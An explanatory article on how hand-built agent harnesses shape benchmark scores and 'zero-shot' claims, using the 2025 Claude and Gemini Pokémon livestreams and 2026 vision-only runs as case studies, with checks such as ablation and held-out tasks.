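# Hand-built task scaffolding and zero-shot claims for language models

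## What a harness is and what a zero-shot claim says

A large language model is a program that takes in text, and often images, and produces text. By itself it cannot press a button in a video game or change a file on a computer. To let it do such things, engineers surround it with ordinary software, called the harness, which passes information to the model, carries out the actions specified in the model's output and determines when the run ends. The model and its harness together make up an agent. An agent's published score on a game or a set of programming problems depends on both, though readers tend to credit the model. An engineer may have written the harness specifically for that task.

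*What makes a harness a harness* (De Macedo, 2026) traces the word "harness" from the tack of a draught horse to the test harness of software engineering, and then to the evaluation harness, a program that assigns benchmark tasks and grades the results. An agent harness, unlike an evaluation harness, acts while the work is going on. "Scaffolding" usually means the same thing as "agent harness", although Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) uses "scaffold" for the instructions and tool descriptions and "harness" for the loop that calls the model. The broad sense, everything in the agent except the model, is more useful for interpreting scores because developers can put knowledge of a task in the instructions as easily as in the loop.

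### One turn of an agent

When an agent plays a puzzle game on a grid, for example, the harness starts each turn by fetching the current screen from the game, perhaps as an image or a table of colours. It then assembles the context, which is all the text and images that the model can read at that moment. Peleg Pelc, Kaminka and Goldberg (2026) write in *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* that a context often includes general instructions, a history of earlier turns, the state of the environment and the available actions, and sometimes goals and reminders. The model returns text, such as a few lines of reasoning and a request to move left. The harness finds the request in the text, sends the move to the game and collects the next screen.

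The model itself keeps nothing between calls. If it is to take account on turn 40 of a door that was locked on turn 12, the harness has to put that fact into the context. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, write the relation as

aₜ ~ π( · | c(sₜ) )

where sₜ is everything the agent has stored at step t, c is the harness's rule for building a context out of it, π is the model and aₜ is the action that comes out. The model has access to c(sₜ) and never to sₜ. Two harnesses with different rules c therefore set the same model different problems, even when the game is identical. Parsing the reply, retrying after an error and stopping are also harness decisions, which is why Zhang and colleagues treat any benchmark score as a joint product of model and harness.

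OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an account of the company's coding agent, defines the context window as the maximum number of tokens (word fragments) in one call, including both input and output. An agent that makes hundreds of tool calls can use up this window, so harnesses often use compaction, which replaces a long history with a summary. Compaction loses some information, and Anthropic warns in the glossary for its coding product Claude Code that instructions given only in conversation may not survive it.

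Another remedy is to give part of the work to a sub-agent, a separate instance of a model with its own prompt and context, which the main instance calls for one kind of job. In the grid game, a sub-agent might receive only a map and a destination and return a list of moves. The two instances can behave differently even with identical weights, because their inputs differ.

Under De Macedo's fairly strict definition, a harness must have a loop, an interface to tools, active management of the context and at least one control that does not depend on the model following instructions. A program that only relays screens and button presses would not qualify. When comparing scores, it is still safer to call such a program a minimal harness, because someone chose the image format, the opening instruction and the number of past turns to include, and each choice can change the score.

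### Two meanings of zero-shot

The term "zero-shot" became common for language models with *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. Brown and colleagues tested the model under three conditions, none of which changed its weights. The few-shot prompts contained worked examples, typically 10 to 100, the one-shot prompts contained one, and the zero-shot prompts contained only an instruction in ordinary language. For instance, a zero-shot translation prompt gives the English and asks for French, without showing any translated pairs. The "zero" refers only to the number of demonstrations in the prompt. Brown and colleagues left open whether a model that succeeds learns the task when prompted or recognises a pattern from its training.

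People who write about agents often use "zero-shot" in a wider sense, to mean that the model did the task without examples, training or tools prepared for it. This idea is older than language models. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) cites a paraphrase of the AI pioneer John McCarthy, in which the goal of AI is machines that do tasks they "have never seen and have not been prepared for beforehand". The ARC Prize Foundation (2026) adopts much the same standard for the official leaderboard of *ARC-AGI-3*, a benchmark of small unfamiliar games.

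A run can easily be zero-shot in the 2020 sense, with no demonstrations in the prompt, and still fail the wider test. Suppose the prompt for the grid game contains no solved levels but includes the hints that switches open doors of the same colour and that it helps to visit the switches early. The run fails the wider test because somebody has played the game and written down what they learned.

*Harness-Delta Attribution* (Ding, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case of harness evolution, a procedure in which a model repeatedly rewrites a harness to raise its score on a fixed set of tasks. One run concerned Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model, on ALFWorld, a simulated household where the agent has to find objects and put them somewhere. The procedure produced a 503-line harness that solved every task in the set. The harness contained a table of likely locations for 47 kinds of object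 and recipes such as using the fridge whenever the task mentions cooling. Nobody had shown the model a worked example, but the perfect score gave no information about the model because the harness never called it.

A minimal harness removes preparation from the scaffolding, but training may also have prepared the model for the task, and inspecting the harness won't reveal that. While testing Gemini 3 Deep Think on an earlier benchmark in its series, the ARC Prize Foundation noticed that the model's reasoning used the benchmark's number codes for colours, even though the prompt did not contain them. The Foundation took this as strong evidence that the training data included a lot of material from the benchmark.

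### Where an engineer's knowledge enters

The observation is the first point at which an engineer can build help into a harness. Instead of a screenshot, the harness can give the model a list of objects with their coordinates and mark the squares the player can walk on. The engineer has then decided which features of the screen matter and done some of the perception that the model would otherwise have to do.

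Splitting a task among several contexts can also build in knowledge of the task. The harness Gemini used to play Pokémon in 2025 had a pathfinder, a sub-agent only for planning routes, which reflects an engineer's finding that route planning is a difficult part of the game that can be handled separately. A sub-agent that provides a fresh context for any long search adds no knowledge of the game.

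Strategic advice in a prompt can serve the same purpose as code, but it is easy to overlook because it looks like simple instruction. In the ALFWorld runs, Ding and colleagues found that the harnesses for the smallest models had become rule-based programs, while those for larger models held similar benchmark-specific knowledge in prompts and templates as well as in fixed rules.

Finally, tools can do part of the task. A calculator is useful almost anywhere, but a program that computes the shortest path through this game's maps may do the reasoning that the test was supposed to measure. Chollet illustrates the problem with ANALOGY, a 1960s program that answered geometric intelligence-test questions. When developers can study the questions in advance, they can solve the abstract problem themselves and write the solution into the program. In Chollet's view, the developers have then taken the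 test instead of the program.

Many parts of a harness contain no knowledge of the task being tested. A file for notes, compaction, a retry after a malformed reply and a limit on the number of steps would be as useful for a spreadsheet task as for a puzzle. A harness is general if an engineer could use all of it unchanged on unrelated work, and task-specific if it contains knowledge of the task being tested. The distinction is not always sharp. An empty notes file is general, but one with ready-made headings for keys, doors and switches gives the model a hint. The ARC Prize Foundation counts even the choice of which tools to supply as preparation, if someone made that choice with the benchmark in mind.

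### Chollet's distinction

Chollet's 2019 paper distinguishes two kinds of generalization. System-centric generalization is a learning system's ability to handle situations it has not encountered. Developer-aware generalization is its ability to handle situations that neither it nor its developer has encountered. In his example, an engineer looks at a sample of images and writes fixed rules for classifying them, so a fair test of the rules must use images outside that sample. Only the developer-aware measure accounts for the prior knowledge that the developer put into the system. The two measures are the same if one counts the developer as part of the system.

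A model may play a level for the first time inside a harness whose author has already solved that level. Success may then show system-centric generalization, but it does not show developer-aware generalization, which the wider zero-shot claim requires. Chollet also distinguishes local generalization, which covers new instances of a known task, from broad generalization, which extends to situations that the creators could not have foreseen. Solving an unseen level of a familiar game is local generalization.

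A task-specific harness is still legitimate. Chollet accepts that performance on one task is the right measure when the system exists only to do that task, and Zhang and colleagues treat harness engineering as part of the agent that people deploy. A firm that needs invoices processed has little reason to care whether the model or the harness is responsible for the result. But its success rate measures the two together, so it is a mistake to attribute that rate to the model alone.

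### Four checks

**Remove the part.** The simplest check is to run the same model with and without a component of the harness. Ding and colleagues made this precise for comparisons between an old harness and an improved one. They add two further runs: the old harness with as much computation as the new one uses, and the new harness with its detected shortcuts disabled. Writing S for the score, they split the gain into

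- T = S(old, extra computation) − S(old)
- O = S(new) − S(new, shortcuts disabled)
- G = S(new, shortcuts disabled) − S(old, extra computation)

The three terms add up to S(new) − S(old). T matters because a harness that sends the model the same question five times and takes the majority answer may score higher from repetition alone. O is a lower bound on overfitting, meaning reliance on peculiarities of the benchmark, because an auditor can disable only the shortcuts the audit has found. The remainder, G, is therefore an upper bound on improvement that might carry over to other work.

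One check is to test the harness on **held-out tasks**, which its builder did not see while building it. *HarnessCompass* (2026), for example, evolved a harness on 50 software-repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified and kept the other 450 for evaluation. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) divided Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, into 45 for training, 10 for validation and 34 for testing. Evolution clearly improved scores on the tasks it was optimising, but on the test tasks the evolved harness raised the score by 1.2 points with Claude Opus 4.6, left it unchanged with GPT-5.4 and lowered it by 1.4 points with GPT-5.4 mini. One task out of 34 is worth almost three points, so these differences are negligible.

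Held-out tasks from the same benchmark are a fairly mild test, however. Ding and colleagues point out that they are often constructed the same way as the tasks the builder saw. A table of soap locations in ALFWorld, for example, would probably help on unseen ALFWorld tasks and be useless elsewhere. Testing on a different benchmark is more demanding. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026) evolved a harness on Terminal-Bench 2 and then ran it on SWE-bench Verified.

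**Swapping the model.** The same researchers built their harness around GPT-5.4 at one reasoning setting, then re-ran it with GPT-5.4 at two other settings and with three models from other developers. If a gain vanishes after the swap, the harness was probably compensating for a quirk of one model. If a very weak model does nearly as well as a strong one, the harness probably accounts for most of the performance. A gain that appears with every model is harder to interpret, because it can come from either a good general harness or a task-specific one built with good knowledge of the task. Zhang and colleagues recommend either fixing one disclosed harness for all models or testing every combination of model and harness. The first option ranks models only under the chosen harness, which is a real limitation because the same model's scores on coding benchmarks can vary widely between harnesses.

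Nobody can tell which tasks were held out without knowing who wrote the harness and what the writer had seen. Experiments can't reveal this, so it has to be disclosed. The writer may be an engineer, another model or the model under test. An engineer who watched earlier runs fail on the test levels has seen those levels, even if no answer went into the code.

### An invented example

Suppose an engineer studies 100 puzzles and builds a harness with a sheet of hints, a solver for one common type of puzzle and an empty notes file. The model solves 10 of the puzzles in a minimal harness and 70 in the new one. A colleague then supplies 100 more puzzles of the same general kind, which the engineer has never seen.

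| Invented results | Minimal harness | New harness | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles the builder saw | 10% | 70% | 60 points |
| Held-out puzzles | 10% | 12% | 2 points |

If the runs are independent, the standard error of the held-out difference is about 4.4 points, so a 2-point gain could easily be due to chance. The agent solves 70% of the puzzles in the first set, but its expected success rate on a new puzzle is near 12%.

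The other checks would help to find which parts of the harness produced the 60-point gain. Suppose the engineer deletes the hints and the solver but keeps the notes file, and the score on the first set drops to 12%. The deleted parts then account for 58 points, and the notes file alone for at most 2. If a much weaker model also went from 3% in the minimal harness to 66% in the full one, that would suggest that following the hints takes little ability. The engineer wrote the hints after going through the first set, which would explain this pattern.

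If the held-out score had risen to 65%, we would interpret the 70% differently, because the engineer's knowledge would have carried over to new puzzles of that kind. The harness would then be a good puzzle harness, but we would still need to test it on something other than puzzles before calling it general.

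## Gemini and Claude play Pokémon in 2025

In the spring of 2025, Anthropic's Claude played Pokémon Red and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro played Pokémon Blue on public livestreams, each inside a harness that an engineer had written for the game. The two editions, from 1996, differ only in a few of the creatures a player can catch. The player walks through towns, caves and buildings, trains a team of creatures to fight, and wins badges from eight gym leaders before a final series of battles. Several areas are mazes, and some have puzzles with moving floors or heavy boulders. Gemini took several hundred hours to finish the game, which takes a person about 26 hours according to *Claude Plays Pokemon*, a blog analysis of Claude's first livestream.

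David Hershey of Anthropic ran the Claude stream, and Anthropic promoted Pokémon as a benchmark when it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February. Joel Zhang, a software engineer unaffiliated with Google, took up the idea and began streaming Gemini on 28 March. By mid-April Gemini was well ahead, and viewers were asking whether it was the better model.

### The two harnesses

Bradshaw (2025), in *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?*, listed eight features that the two harnesses shared. Both gave the model a prompt with advice on the game, annotated screenshots, data from the game's memory, a place to save text, a way to press buttons and a pathfinding tool. Both also summarised older history and used a second instance of the model to criticise the first.

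The two harnesses differed a good deal in their details. The table shows Claude's harness from the first livestream (it appears to have changed later) and Gemini's in roughly its final form. The Gemini column draws on Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (Gemini Team, 2025) and Zhang's page about the stream, *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025).

| Part | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Screen | Screenshot with a coordinate grid | Screenshot with a coordinate grid |
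| Data from game memory | Location, money, badges, items, team, walkable squares on the current screen | Position, team, map details, the type of each explored square |
| Map | Current screen only | Text map of all explored ground, with exits labelled and a count of visits to each square |
| Notes | Editable file with headings for status, progress, objectives and inventory | Three ranked goals, plus entries for contingency plans, preparation, exploration and team composition |
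| Summaries | Whenever the history passes a set number of turns | Every 100 turns, with a further compression every 1,000 |
| Critic instance | Reviews the notes after each summary | Criticises play every 25 turns and suggests what to do next |
| Route planning | Navigator: code that walks to any reachable square on the screen | Pathfinder: another Gemini instance that works out a route by reasoning |
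| Puzzle specialist | None | Boulder puzzle strategist, also a Gemini instance |

The summaries are general, and a critic would be too if its prompt were worded differently. Claude's notes file is a borderline case because it has ready-made headings. The scaffolding in the rows on game memory, the map, routes and boulders is clearly task-specific.

Both harnesses did much of the work of reading the screen for the models. Julian Togelius, quoted in NYU's *AI models compete in classic Pokémon game challenge*, says the first difficulty for a language model in a game is working out what the pixels mean. Gemini 2.5 Pro did well on tests with real-world images, but the Gemini Team found that it had trouble with the raw pixels of the Game Boy screen. Zhang's harness therefore took the information from the game's memory and put it into the context as text. During one part of the game, Zhang removed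 the images, and Gemini played about as well without them.

Claude had less of this help. Its overlay showed its position and marked the walkable squares in view, but Claude still mistook an ordinary house for a Pokémon Center, where players heal their teams. Bradshaw considered Gemini's fuller labels and text map a significant advantage.

Bradshaw thought Claude arguably had the better tool for route planning. Claude named a square on the screen, and Hershey's navigator read the tile data, computed the shortest route and pressed the buttons. This made it much like the programs Chollet criticises, in which the developer has already solved part of the test. A commenter under Bradshaw's post objected that the navigator reached only squares in view, so Claude still had to realise that it must go around a wall. Both points are correct. Zhang's pathfinder could plan a route halfway across a map,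 provided that Gemini had already explored the ground, but it relied on Gemini to compute the route, and Gemini could get it wrong.

### What a separate context did for mazes and boulders

The Rocket Hideout is a criminal gang's base with floor tiles that send the player sliding in a fixed direction. On its third basement floor, the correct staircase lies to the south and looks close, but the player can reach it only by a long detour. Gemini kept getting lost there. Bradshaw reports that Zhang once told it directly to stay on that floor and solve the maze, but Gemini left anyway. On 14 April Zhang added the pathfinder, and Gemini then solved the maze.

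In rough outline, the main instance of Gemini chose a destination and called the pathfinder for a route. The harness then started another instance with a prompt only about finding paths. This second instance searched for a path in its reasoning, checked it against the map and returned a plan, which the main instance could carry out as button presses.

The two instances had the same weights, so the improvement must have come from the inputs. The Gemini Team describe two problems with the main instance's context. Once the context grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, Gemini tended to repeat actions from its history instead of forming new plans, though the team call this observation anecdotal. Mistakes could also persist in the goals and summaries, which the team call "context poisoning". For example, Gemini spent many hours looking for tea to give to a thirsty guard because the remakes require it,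 but the item does not exist in Pokémon Blue.

A fresh instance can start without any of this. The pathfinder was also told to produce the whole route at once, and the team found that Gemini could often solve hard mazes with that instruction if the context was not too long. But a small context can't be the full explanation, because the pathfinder often had to reason over more than 100,000 tokens. It found routes of up to 50 actions, and in extreme cases 150. Removing the irrelevant history and narrowing the question may have mattered more than reducing the amount of text.

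The Gemini Team name the critic instance, which had the same context as the main instance, as one source of Gemini's fixations on false ideas. A second instance given the same mistaken notes can easily repeat the mistake.

The boulder puzzles come late in the game, in a cave called Victory Road. As in the crate-pushing game Sokoban, the player has to push boulders onto switches to open the way, often by a long detour. Gemini solved two of the four puzzles there without a specialist but made slow progress on the others, so Zhang added the boulder puzzle strategist. Its prompt explained how boulders move, how to check a path and how to write down the answer, but contained no solutions. With that prompt, Gemini solved some complex boulder puzzles on the first attempt. Zhang writes that Gemini could occasionally succeed without the strategist, and that the extra instance made it more reliable.

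A general harness could offer a fresh instance for any hard sub-problem and let the model decide when to use it. Zhang made that decision for Gemini after watching it stall on routes and boulders. An agent in an unfamiliar game would have to notice that it was failing and work out why. The strategist's prompt also gave Gemini the rules for boulders, which it would otherwise have had to discover by experiment.

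Gemini still had to use some judgement of its own, since the main instance chose when to call a specialist. It did not always choose well, and sometimes went long stretches without using the pathfinder when its team was low on health.

In both the Gemini and Claude projects, the model wrote much of the harness, but a person who had seen the game decided what should go into it. According to the Gemini Team, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote most of the text of both prompts. They take this as a sign that it could plausibly create such tools unaided, which Zhang's later harnesses let Gemini try. But writing a prompt on request is easier than recognising that one is needed. A reply under Bradshaw's post makes a similar point about the rest of the harness, saying that Gemini wrote much of the code but only followed instructions and did not design or test it. Hershey also delegated much of his programming,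 including the overlay, to Anthropic's coding agent, as Engadget's *Claude isn't a great Pokémon player, and that's okay* reports.

### Did the pathfinder's prompt name an algorithm?

If Zhang told the pathfinder exactly how to search, he supplied part of the reasoning as well as the map. The published accounts differ.

| Account | Description of the method |
|---|---|
| Command on the Twitch stream, as Bradshaw quoted it in April | Gemini simulates breadth-first search by pure reasoning |
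| Comment under Bradshaw's post | The prompt specifies exactly which algorithm to follow |
| Zhang's page, archived on 12 June | Gemini simulates algorithms such as breadth-first search, but can choose whichever method it thinks best |
| The Gemini Team's report | The prompt asks Gemini to simulate a path-finding algorithm and leaves the choice open |

Breadth-first search is a textbook way to find a shortest path. It marks every square one move from the start, then every square two moves away, and continues until it reaches the destination. In a maze with sliding floors, a move ends wherever the slide stops.

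All four accounts could be accurate if Zhang loosened the prompt between April and June, and he was still changing the harness in April. The commenter may also have been relying on the stream command. Hershey had released a stripped-down version of his harness, but Bradshaw could not find public code for either full harness, so the wording of Zhang's prompt remains uncertain.

Naming breadth-first search is a modest hint, because a model trained on a large amount of programming text has almost certainly encountered it. The search would be useless without a reliable record of which squares connect to which, and the harness supplied that record in every version. With a labelled text map, solving the Rocket Hideout maze takes long and careful reasoning. A player with only the screen would also have to recognise the sliding tiles and remember where each one leads.

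### The April comparison

In April, Logan Kilpatrick, who leads product for Google AI Studio, posted that Gemini had won its fifth badge. He added that the next best model had three, "though with a different agent harness" (quoted in BusinessGhana's *Gemini has beaten Pokémon Blue*). Bradshaw estimated that Gemini was nearly twice as far through the game. Gemini had used about 68,000 actions, while Claude had used about 215,000.

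The action counts exaggerate the difference somewhat, because Claude's count includes almost three weeks of being stuck after its latest notable advance, at about 118,000 actions, while Gemini's omits roughly the first 48 hours of its run. Actions are also hard to compare because agents can send a different number of button presses in each one, as the Gemini Team mention in their report.

Chance also strongly affects single runs. Claude spent 78 hours in Mt. Moon, an early cave, during one run. In the next run, it had been there for over 24 hours when *Claude Plays Pokemon* described it. Gemini failed one attempt at the Safari Zone, a wildlife park with a step limit, because its bag was too full to accept an item it needed. Bradshaw thought a rigorous test would need at least ten full playthroughs, which might take a year.

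More runs would not have solved the main difficulty, which is that the model and the harness changed together. Write P(m, h) for the progress of model m in harness h, with G and C for Gemini and Claude and h_G and h_C for their harnesses. The gap that everyone saw is

P(G, h_G) − P(C, h_C) = [P(G, h_G) − P(C, h_G)] + [P(C, h_G) − P(C, h_C)]

The first bracket is Gemini's advantage over Claude when both use Gemini's harness. The second is Claude's gain from moving to that harness. Calculating either requires P(C, h_G), Claude's progress in Zhang's harness, but in June Zhang's page still listed runs with Claude as a future plan. Zhang guessed that the second bracket was larger. When a Reddit user asked why Gemini had been so much more successful, he answered, "Better framework, in my opinion."

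### The May completion and the second run

Gemini finished Pokémon Blue on 2 May after 813 hours. The Gemini Team call this the development run because Zhang modified the harness as difficulties arose. Gemini therefore played the early part of the game with a different harness from the one it finished with.

Zhang maintained that his interventions improved Gemini's general reasoning and were never specific hints, with one exception. Because of a bug in the original game, he had told Gemini to talk to a gang member twice to get a key. The Decoder's *Google's reasoning LLM Gemini 2.5 Pro beats Pokémon Blue* reports that he also limited the use of items for escaping from caves. The direct instruction to stay on a floor of the Rocket Hideout is also hard to reconcile with his account, although it gave away no route and Gemini ignored it. Zhang also pointed out that Hershey had refined the Claude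 harness before its stream began. Unlike Zhang's adjustments, Hershey's were not visible to viewers as he made them.

The second run began on 22 May with a fixed harness, and Gemini finished in 406.5 hours, almost exactly half the time of the first run. Zhang's rule was to step in only if a limitation of the system left Gemini completely stuck, and then to restart from the beginning. This removes the objection that he was helping along the way and shows that one unchanged agent could play the whole game.

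The time saved can't all be credited to the finished tools, because Zhang also used a newer version of Gemini 2.5 Pro and changed the prompt for the second run. The second run was also harder in one respect, since Gemini took on the Seafoam Islands, a hard optional dungeon it had skipped the first time. In the Safari Zone, Gemini needed 5 attempts to collect two required moves, compared with 17 in the first run, but the newer model and changed prompt may also explain part of that difference.

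The new prompt told Gemini to act as a newcomer and disregard what it knew about the game, in order to prevent errors like the search for tea and test its reasoning more cleanly. The Gemini Team think that this worked at least partly, but that it may also have kept Gemini from using helpful knowledge. Such an instruction can't remove what the model learned in training. According to Zhang's page from the same period, the critic instance was suggesting a "Walkthrough" from Gemini's training data, so the main instance could still get knowledge of the game from the critic unless Zhang had given the critic the same instruction.

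The second run was not a held-out test either, even with a fixed harness. Zhang had watched Gemini go through the game once, and Blue was the first Pokémon game he had played himself, so he knew which obstacles were coming. His harness already contained a specialist for two of them.

The Seafoam Islands are a partial exception. Zhang had added the strategist for Victory Road, and Gemini used it for boulder puzzles across the five floors of this dungeon, which it had not entered in the first run. In Chollet's terms this is only local generalization, and it doesn't show how the harness would do in a game without boulder puzzles.

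### Different Gemini models in one harness

The Gemini Team compared different Gemini models in Zhang's harness, all starting with the same creature, and found that the choice of model strongly affected progress. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller and faster model, could not plan routes as long as those of 2.5 Pro and often failed to find simpler ones. The harness supplied a labelled map and a path-finding prompt, but the model still had to search for the route itself.

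The team measured progress mainly in hours, partly because Flash acted much faster but needed more actions. They recommend reading action counts together with time or cost. Ranking by actions alone would penalise a quick, cheap model, while ranking by hours alone would hide how many of its actions were wasted.

This comparison changes the model but keeps the harness fixed, so it avoids the confusion of April. But it covers only one family of models, and Zhang built the harness while watching 2.5 Pro, so the prompts and tools may suit that model's weaknesses better than those of other models. Zhang later used the same method to race Gemini 3 Pro against 2.5 Pro in a sequel, as *Gemini 3 Pro vs 2.5 Pro in Pokemon Crystal* describes.

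*Orak* (2025), a benchmark that uses several video games, provides some evidence of how Claude and Gemini compare in the same set-up. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 83.3 on Pokémon Red, DeepSeek-R1 75.0, Claude 3.7 63.9 and GPT-4o 38.9. GPT-4o mini, o3-mini and all six small open models scored 0. Part of Gemini's lead in April may therefore have come from the model itself. However, the scores are averages over only three trials, and the runs were far shorter than the livestreams, with a limit of 1,000 game steps for the open models. Claude's score also rose to 72.2 when it received images as well as text, so the size of the gap depends on the input the harness gives the model, even within one benchmark.

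One episode from the livestream is also hard to credit to the engineer. The slope of the Cycling Road pushes the player south, and two of its squares have no exit except to the north. A person can escape by pressing buttons quickly, but Zhang's harness put a delay between presses, which created a trap that does not exist in the normal game. After four hours of failed attempts, Gemini escaped by using Fly, a move that carries the player to a town they have already visited. The Gemini Team argue that no training text could have described this situation. Gemini probably knew what Fly does from training or from earlier play, but nobody had prepared it to use the move to escape that trap.

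### The dispute over the map

Bradshaw argued that with too much scaffolding "we're hardly even testing the models, just the harnesses". He thought Pokémon was a good benchmark only if a model could manage mostly on its own, without specialised tools. Too little scaffolding is also a problem, because a test that every model fails can't rank them. *Research Notes* describes trials by a friend of Bradshaw's with a thinner harness, in which models from three companies struggled even to leave the bedroom where the game begins.

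Hershey seems to have been aware of the problem when he built his harness. He said he deliberately didn't design it for the best possible chance of beating the game, and that building a better Pokémon program with Claude in the loop would be trivial. Bradshaw doubted that it would be trivial.

The text map was the most contested part of Zhang's harness. Zhang accepted that whether it counts as cheating is subjective, but he thought it does not, because people naturally build a mental map as they play and the text map makes up for current language models' inability to do this independently. He also limited the map to ground that Gemini had explored, and decided against giving Gemini an outside walkthrough.

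This is a reasonable defence of giving Gemini a record of visited places, but a weaker defence of everything else the map contained. The harness read each square's type directly from the game's memory, so Gemini received correct labels for sliding tiles and exits that a person would have to recognise and might misidentify. The map also retained everything recorded on it. Gemini may have had a weak form of the missing ability, since Bradshaw's friend thought it notably better than the other models at making its own map, and supplying a map hides that difference.

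The disagreement depends partly on what one wants to learn. Supplying a reliable map makes sense when testing whether a model can plan over weeks with one, but exploring and remembering are a large part of playing an unfamiliar game as a person would. Zhang wanted to see how far Gemini could get with the right tools, and did not claim to test whether it could play as a person would. On his page, he asked readers not to treat the stream as a benchmark for how well a language model can play Pokémon, and said that direct comparisons were impossible because the two models had different tools and received different information.

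A commenter accused Bradshaw of attacking a straw man, because nobody had called the stream a rigorous test, and asked why a model getting so far with fairly light scaffolding shouldn't count as a win. The straw man objection is fair in the case of Zhang, and also of Kilpatrick, whose post mentioned the different harness. Other public claims had no such caveat. When Gemini finished, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, posted "What a finish! Gemini 2.5 Pro just completed Pokémon Blue!" His post named only the model, although the model and its harness completed the game together.

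Anthropic's side made a broader claim. In February the company attributed Claude's progress to its "extended thinking and agent training", and in Engadget's article Hershey describes throwing a model at a game with "no preparation, no guidance". This may fairly describe Claude's training, since Anthropic had not trained it to play Pokémon Red, although Claude did know the gym leaders and their order. It does not describe the agent on the stream, which had an overlay from the game's memory, a navigator and a prompt with tips. With their harnesses, neither Claude nor Gemini was playing zero-shot in the wider sense.

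Claude's harness still gave less help with the hardest parts of the game, and some observers came to prefer it for that reason. *Claude Plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 follow up* calls the Claude stream the best test of underlying progress in language models, because similar projects use harnesses that help much more. Claude did not finish Pokémon Red until 2026, and *On getting unstuck* partly credits tools such as one for saving screenshots to look at later.

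## Pokémon from screenshots alone in 2026

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each reported that a model had finished a Pokémon game from screenshots alone, without the maps and memory data used in the 2025 streams. A year earlier, Bradshaw's friend had run Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 on Pokémon Red in nearly identical thin harnesses, and the models struggled even with some of that help. *Research Notes* describes what went wrong and which aids the friend added in response.

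### The thin harness of 2025

The friend started from Hershey's stripped-down code, which gave the model a screenshot and some text from the game's memory. In the opening bedroom, the models usually walked to the bed or a plant, mistaking it for the staircase, and then wandered for another 50 to 70 actions before finding the real one. They also saw buildings on empty ground. The friend coloured blocked squares red and open ones cyan, which reduced these errors, but the models still sometimes tried to walk through red squares.

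The models did not always use the aids they were given. At first, Claude almost never called the navigation tool because it could not tell which square was which, and it used the tool only intermittently even after the friend wrote coordinates on the screenshot. A tool for attaching permanent labels to places needed "aggressive coaching" in the prompt, including an instruction to label every door and staircase after going through it. Marking visited squares in blue had little effect until the prompt told Claude to use them for a depth-first search, which follows one branch of a maze to its end before trying the next. Claude then made a fair attempt at an early forest maze but gave up just short of the exit. The models also contradicted the harness about which town they were in, until the prompt sternly warned them that the location came from the game's memory.

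By then the prompt included much of what the friend had learned from watching the models fail. *Open Source LLM Pokémon Scaffold* describes a later version, which adds a second model instance for exploring and a tool that walks to known coordinates, and reports that all of this helped only somewhat.

The models failed despite knowing about the game. All three knew that Professor Oak first appears in the grass north of the starting town, but they often mistook an assistant in the laboratory for him and then spent hundreds of actions trying to advance the scene.

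### One harness for several models

Karten, Grigsby and colleagues (2026) turned this kind of comparison into a benchmark in *The PokeAgent Challenge*. Its speedrunning track covers Pokémon Emerald from the start through the defeat of the first gym leader and is divided into 15 milestones. It ranks agents by milestones reached and then by time. The game keeps running while the model generates its response.

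To separate the effects of the harness from those of the model, the team describe each agent by its state representation, tools, memory, feedback and fine-tuning. They then run five models in one harness and compare that harness with ordinary coding agents built on the same kinds of model. Their harness is heavily task-specific, with a pathfinding tool and sub-agents for battles and gym puzzles. When the agent is stuck, another sub-agent compares the agent's situation with the game's true map data.

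| Set-up | Result on the route to the first gym |
|---|---|
| Model calls without a harness | Effectively 0% |
| Coding agents (Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI) with game tools | Lost track of their progress over thousands of decisions |
| Team's harness, Gemini 3 Flash | All milestones in about 2 h 24 min on average |
| Team's harness, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | All milestones in 6 h 25 min to 20 h 45 min |
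| Average human player | 1 h 22 min |

The coding agents also had a pathfinder and access to the game state, so those two aids can't explain why the team's harness did better. The team credits the harness's long-term memory and detailed plans, which a general harness could also provide. But the harnesses differed in several parts, including the puzzle specialist and the map data, so the comparison can't show how much each part contributed.

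Karten and colleagues conclude that a model needs a harness to make any progress. But they count memory as part of the harness, so their 0% applies to a model without even a notes file. It does not measure how a model would do with screenshots, notes and a way to press buttons.

In its entry, a team called Deepest gave Gemini 2.5 Flash no map data from the game's memory, and its pathfinder used only ground the agent had explored. But the harness still included both a guidebook that listed which starting creature would have an advantage in the first gym and pictures of the buildings the agent had to find. The agent finished in 649 actions, the fewest of any entry.

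Karten and colleagues list the Claude, Gemini and GPT streams and their own agent as "zero-shot" under the heading of fine-tuning. The term means only that the models had no further training for the task, since all of these agents had tools or game data chosen for Pokémon.

### The FireRed announcements

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and announced that the model had beaten Pokémon FireRed, a 2004 remake of Red, with a "minimal, vision-only harness". According to the caption of a time-lapse video, the model received raw screenshots, with no maps, navigation aids or extra information about the state of the game. The company said earlier Claude models had struggled with FireRed even with additional tools.

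OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published on 29 July, mentions in passing that GPT-5.6 Sol beat FireRed with a vision-only harness on the GPT_Plays_Pokemon stream. In 2025, the stream's harness supplied the player's location, data about the team and the colours of map squares, along with a goal tracker and a notepad. "Vision-only" implies that the harness no longer supplied the game data, but it could have kept the goal tracker and notepad.

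Neither company described the rest of its harness, so for *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, Hu (2026) built a harness of about 800 lines to match Anthropic's description and published the code, prompt and logs.

| Part | Fable 5, Anthropic's run | GPT-5.6 Sol | Fable 5, Hu's run |
|---|---|---|---|
| View of the game | Raw screenshots | "Vision-only" | One enlarged screenshot per turn |
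| Maps and navigation aids | None | Not stated | None |
| Button tool | Not stated | Not stated | Presses a sequence of buttons, with advice to keep it to 1–5 |
| Older history | Not stated | Not stated | Replaced by the model's own summary every 20 turns |
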